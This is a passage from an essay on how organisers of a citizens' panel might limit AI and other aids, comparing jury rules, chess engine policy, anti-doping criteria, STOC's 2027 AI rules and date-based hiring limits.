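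In Carr's view, this doesn't count against everyday judgments, because conventions help people rely on one another. Suppose one zoologist wants to see 23 quokkas (small Australian marsupials) with black noses before being 80% confident that all quokkas have them, and another needs only 19. Neither number has to be correct. But if both zoologists use the same number, each can take over the other's conclusions without redoing the work.

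Carr writes about mental limits, and extending the point to tools takes a short further step. "She reasoned well for someone without a calculator" and "she reasoned badly for someone with a library and a chatbot" can both be true of the same citizen on the same day. Each is clear once the listener knows which aids the speaker holds fixed.

Carr does recognise one standard that holds no mental limits fixed, that of a perfect reasoner who forgets nothing and sees every logical consequence. She thinks it is the only one free of convention. A critic could urge the organisers to judge their panel by it and stop drawing lines. The organisers could use it to measure how far the citizens fall short, but not to decide which aids to allow, because a perfect reasoner would have no use for a calculator, or for an adviser who only points out what follows from things she already believes.

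### Juries, chessboards and caffeine

Judges in many countries forbid jurors to do their own research. In 2012, an English court jailed a juror for six months after she looked up a defendant online and told other jurors what she had found. Jurors do get help from witnesses, experts and lawyers. The ban exists so that both sides can challenge everything the jury relies on, which they can't do with a web page that a juror reads at home. The rule is awkward at the edge, because a juror who works as a nurse can't set aside what she knows about bruises but may not look them up on her phone. The ban's purpose would also lead the panel's organisers to forbid private chats with a bot but accept an AI-written summary that every member reads and that experts on each side can attack.

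Chess draws the line on outside help in two different places. Players who meet at a board may not consult an engine (a chess program), a book or their own notes during the game. They prepare at home with engines for months, though, and top players make many of their opening moves from memory of that preparation. In correspondence chess, where players have days to think about a move, the International Correspondence Chess Federation allows engines. Engines play so well that nearly all games between the leading correspondence players now end in draws.

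Neither version is the true form of chess. Organisers of face-to-face events want to know who plays better in the room and can search players at the door, but nobody can watch a correspondence player at home for the year or more a game may last. A citizens' panel that meets in one building for a weekend could enforce the face-to-face rule, but one that meets online for six months would be relying on its members' honesty.

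Anti-doping officials must draw a line on a continuum that runs from breakfast to steroids. The World Anti-Doping Agency may ban a substance only if it meets two of three criteria: it can improve performance, it may endanger the athlete's health, or it violates the spirit of sport. If one criterion were enough, the agency could ban anything that helps, including a good diet. If all three were required, it couldn't ban a powerful drug that posed no health risk. The agency doesn't have to ban a substance that meets two criteria. Caffeine, which improves endurance, came off the banned list in 2004.

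WADA also deals with help that came before the contest. Athletes can't be charged for taking a substance before the rules applied to them, but they commit a violation if it is still in their bodies once the rules apply. Chess organisers ignore engine preparation. The panel's organisers might prefer WADA's approach, since years of talking to an adviser may still affect a member's vote, but they have no laboratory test for that effect.

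*The World Anti-Doping Code* is updated every six years, and *The 2027 Code Companion for Athletes* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the start date of the next version. A fixed schedule lets a line follow technology without moving mid-competition.

The panel's organisers could borrow the two-of-three form and exclude any aid that meets at least two of these conditions: many members would rely on it, members can't question or check it, and it weighs the reasons on their behalf. A shared calculator meets only the first, since anyone can redo the sums. A newspaper columnist whom half the members read meets the first two and would be excluded despite being human. A chatbot that gives half the panel its verdict without reasons meets all three.

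### A video and a date

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, decided not to ban AI for its 2027 edition. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding them, and the committee feared talks by speakers who can't answer basic questions. Authors, committee members and reviewers may all use AI, but authors must also submit a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one of them explains the work. The *Author Video Instructions* allow AI help with slides and editing, but an author must do the presenting. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, though they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

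The committee also limited each author to five submissions. Nobody could show that five is better than four or six, but the reason for having a limit is clear, since a committee of 99 people can properly discuss only so many papers. STOC had received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years, and the committee thought 1,200 to 1,600 a reasonable forecast for 2027. The actual total was 1,665, but it might have been higher without the limit.

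*The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, warns that reviewers who judge a video of an author explaining a paper may be influenced by unconscious bias and may put non-native speakers of English at a disadvantage. It adds that an AI system could generate such a video, but that this would be prohibitively expensive for now. So the test works partly because faking a video is too expensive, and the organisers will need a different test once it becomes affordable.

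Another group in the same field drew its line at a date. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes a statement in which theory faculty advise departments on hiring. They suggest that departments consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, along with any number of earlier ones, and examine more thoroughly than before how well candidates understand them, for example in a blackboard talk.

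Proofs didn't change on 1 July, yet a paper that an AI system mostly wrote in June is exempt from the limit, while one that somebody worked out by hand in August competes for one of three places. Still, anyone can check a date, and candidates who wrote many papers under the old customs don't lose credit for them.

Whether the date is justified depends on what the limit is for. Fortnow asks why it took the AI era for the field to put quality over quantity, and describes years of researchers publishing results just good enough for a conference to accept. If the faculty think counting papers is a poor way to judge people, that concern applies equally to papers from 2019, and the date only protects expectations. If they think a long list of papers is weaker evidence about its author now that AI can write them, a date somewhere around 2026 makes sense, and July is as good as May.

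### Four ways to draw the line

Organisers can draw a line by source, excluding whatever an AI system wrote, as FAccT did with text in 2026. They can draw it by date, allowing only material from before, say, the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They can draw it by function, letting AI do some jobs but not others. Or they can allow any aid and then test whether members understand their conclusions, as STOC does with its authors.

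Rivelli draws a detailed line by function, based on the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's distinction between discovering an idea and justifying it. A small group of experts states a moral principle and works with an AI system to draft several rival proposals, each of which must be a step-by-step procedure that a person can check. A committee of different people then meets without AI to choose, amend or reject the proposals, and records its own reasons.

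Rivelli expects the objection that such a committee would rubber-stamp the machine's work. Rivelli replies that rival options force members to compare, that finding a flaw in a procedure is easier than arguing with a wise-sounding statement, and that members who must write down their own reasons can't simply rely on the AI's. These safeguards are plausible, though Rivelli reports no experiment on them.

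They also leave the AI system in control of the options. Suppose it drafts three proposals for the citizens' panel: fund plan A, fund plan B, or split the money. Members could compare all three carefully and defend their choice well without noticing that "create nobody" was missing. Rivelli would let them send the list back, but they would first have to notice the omission. Organisers could reduce this danger by having members write down their own options before they see the AI's.

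Rivelli holds that an AI system's argument can't justify anything by itself because no AI system can take responsibility for a claim. On this view, the argument is like a found object until a person examines and adopts it. But an argument in an anonymous pamphlet seems to be in much the same position, so this reason separates sources that someone answers for from sources that nobody answers for. That division only roughly matches the one between people and machines.

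The four lines give different answers in awkward cases.

| Case | By source | By date | By function | By testing understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spell-checker | Out, if it uses a language model | In, if it is an old version | In, if it changes only spelling | In |
| Machine translation of a speech | Out | In, if the software is old enough | Unclear | In |
| Search results with an AI summary | Links in, summary out | Old pages in, summary out | In while members gather ideas, out while they decide | In |
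| Philosopher who consulted a chatbot | Doubtful | Out in person, in on an old recording | In, if she used it for ideas and supplies her own reasons | In, if she can answer questions without it |

Spell-checkers are a problem only for a line drawn by source, and even supporters of such a line would make an exception for them. STOC's call for papers makes a similar exception in its disclosure rule, which requires authors to declare substantive use of AI but not minor copy-editing or grammar corrections. That exception is also hard to apply in some cases, because a tool that changes "plan A might be worse" to "plan A is worse" has tidied the style but also altered the claim.

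Translation is a more serious problem, because a panel that speaks for humanity can't do without it. If the line strictly depends on the source of the help, the organisers would have to hire human interpreters or choose citizens who share a language. Rivelli's split doesn't settle the case, because members need translation both when they discuss reasons and when they look for ideas, yet the translator isn't supposed to contribute reasons or ideas. A test of understanding can miss a mistranslation. If the software translates "welfare" with a word that means income, a member may perfectly explain a claim that nobody made. The organisers could catch this by having someone else translate the speech back.

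A search page can show AI summaries beside ordinary links, which fall on opposite sides of the source line. Organisers can separate the two, as the researchers in the biology trial did by blocking the summaries with firewalls. The organisers' rule should exclude "text written by AI", because search engines also use machine learning to rank links, and a literal ban on AI would remove the links too.

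The philosopher is the hardest to classify, because "consulted" can mean many things. Gasarch (2026), in *What is the points of AI-disclosure?*, lists four grades of AI use in a research paper. AI may have proofread it, shortened its proofs, answered the author's questions, or supplied both questions and answers. The philosopher could have had any of these kinds of help with the talk. Gasarch wonders what readers should do with such a disclosure, since authors are responsible for their papers anyway.

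The panel's organisers would have a use for it. If all their experts consulted the same chatbot, their agreement is worth little more than one opinion, because their judgments lack the independence that Condorcet's theorem assumes. Honest answers would be hard to get, though. Fortnow expects people to word their disclosures carefully, and perhaps misleadingly, once others use them to judge researchers. Questioning the philosopher in a room without devices would show whether she understands her argument, but not where she got it.

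### Which line for which purpose

No line suits all four of the purposes that a panel without AI may serve.

| Line | Detecting steering | Measuring improvement | Preserving ability | Conclusions of one's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By source | Good, if it also covers papers and experts | Good, if both panels have the same other aids | Good for judging without AI | Weak, since members can copy a human expert |
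| By date | Good for materials, but not for people | Weak, since old materials are also out of date | Weak, since old books don't make anyone practise | Weak |
| By function | Weak, since AI chooses the options | Partial, since it tests AI in only one role | Good for weighing reasons, weak for finding them | Good |
| By testing understanding | Weak, since a steered member may explain the argument well | Good as a way to score both panels | Good, if members take the tests without AI | Good, but not sufficient |

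The date line handles steering best because a new adviser can't have influenced an old book, though it may have influenced the book's reader. Organisers who want to detect steering could use old briefing papers, apply a rule by source to the discussions, and add a short factual update written by people who declare that they used no AI.

The test of understanding only partly checks whether a person's conclusion is their own. A member may be able to explain totalism perfectly and still vote for it only because the adviser did. The result also depends on the examiner. A totalist examiner may sincerely believe that anyone who rejects totalism has failed to understand it, and examiners with worse motives can use a test to exclude people, as they did with literacy tests for voters. A safer test would ask members to state the view they reject in words that its supporters accept.

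Drawing the line by function or by understanding still requires keeping AI out of something. Rivelli's committee meets without AI, STOC's authors must present their own videos, and a candidate at a blackboard works without AI. These bans last for an hour or a day instead of a whole project, so organisers can enforce them by collecting phones at the door. Like a closed-book ballot, they help preserve an ability but are little use for detecting steering.

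When several lines are defensible, organisers may be tempted to choose one after the count to get the result they prefer. Suppose panels give 45 yes votes when the organisers exclude all AI, 49 when they allow translation and spell-checkers, and 53 when they also allow AI summaries of search results. Only the last is a majority of the 101, so the organisers could get either result and give a respectable reason for it. They should therefore publish the rule before anyone votes and, if they can afford all three kinds of panel, publish all three totals.
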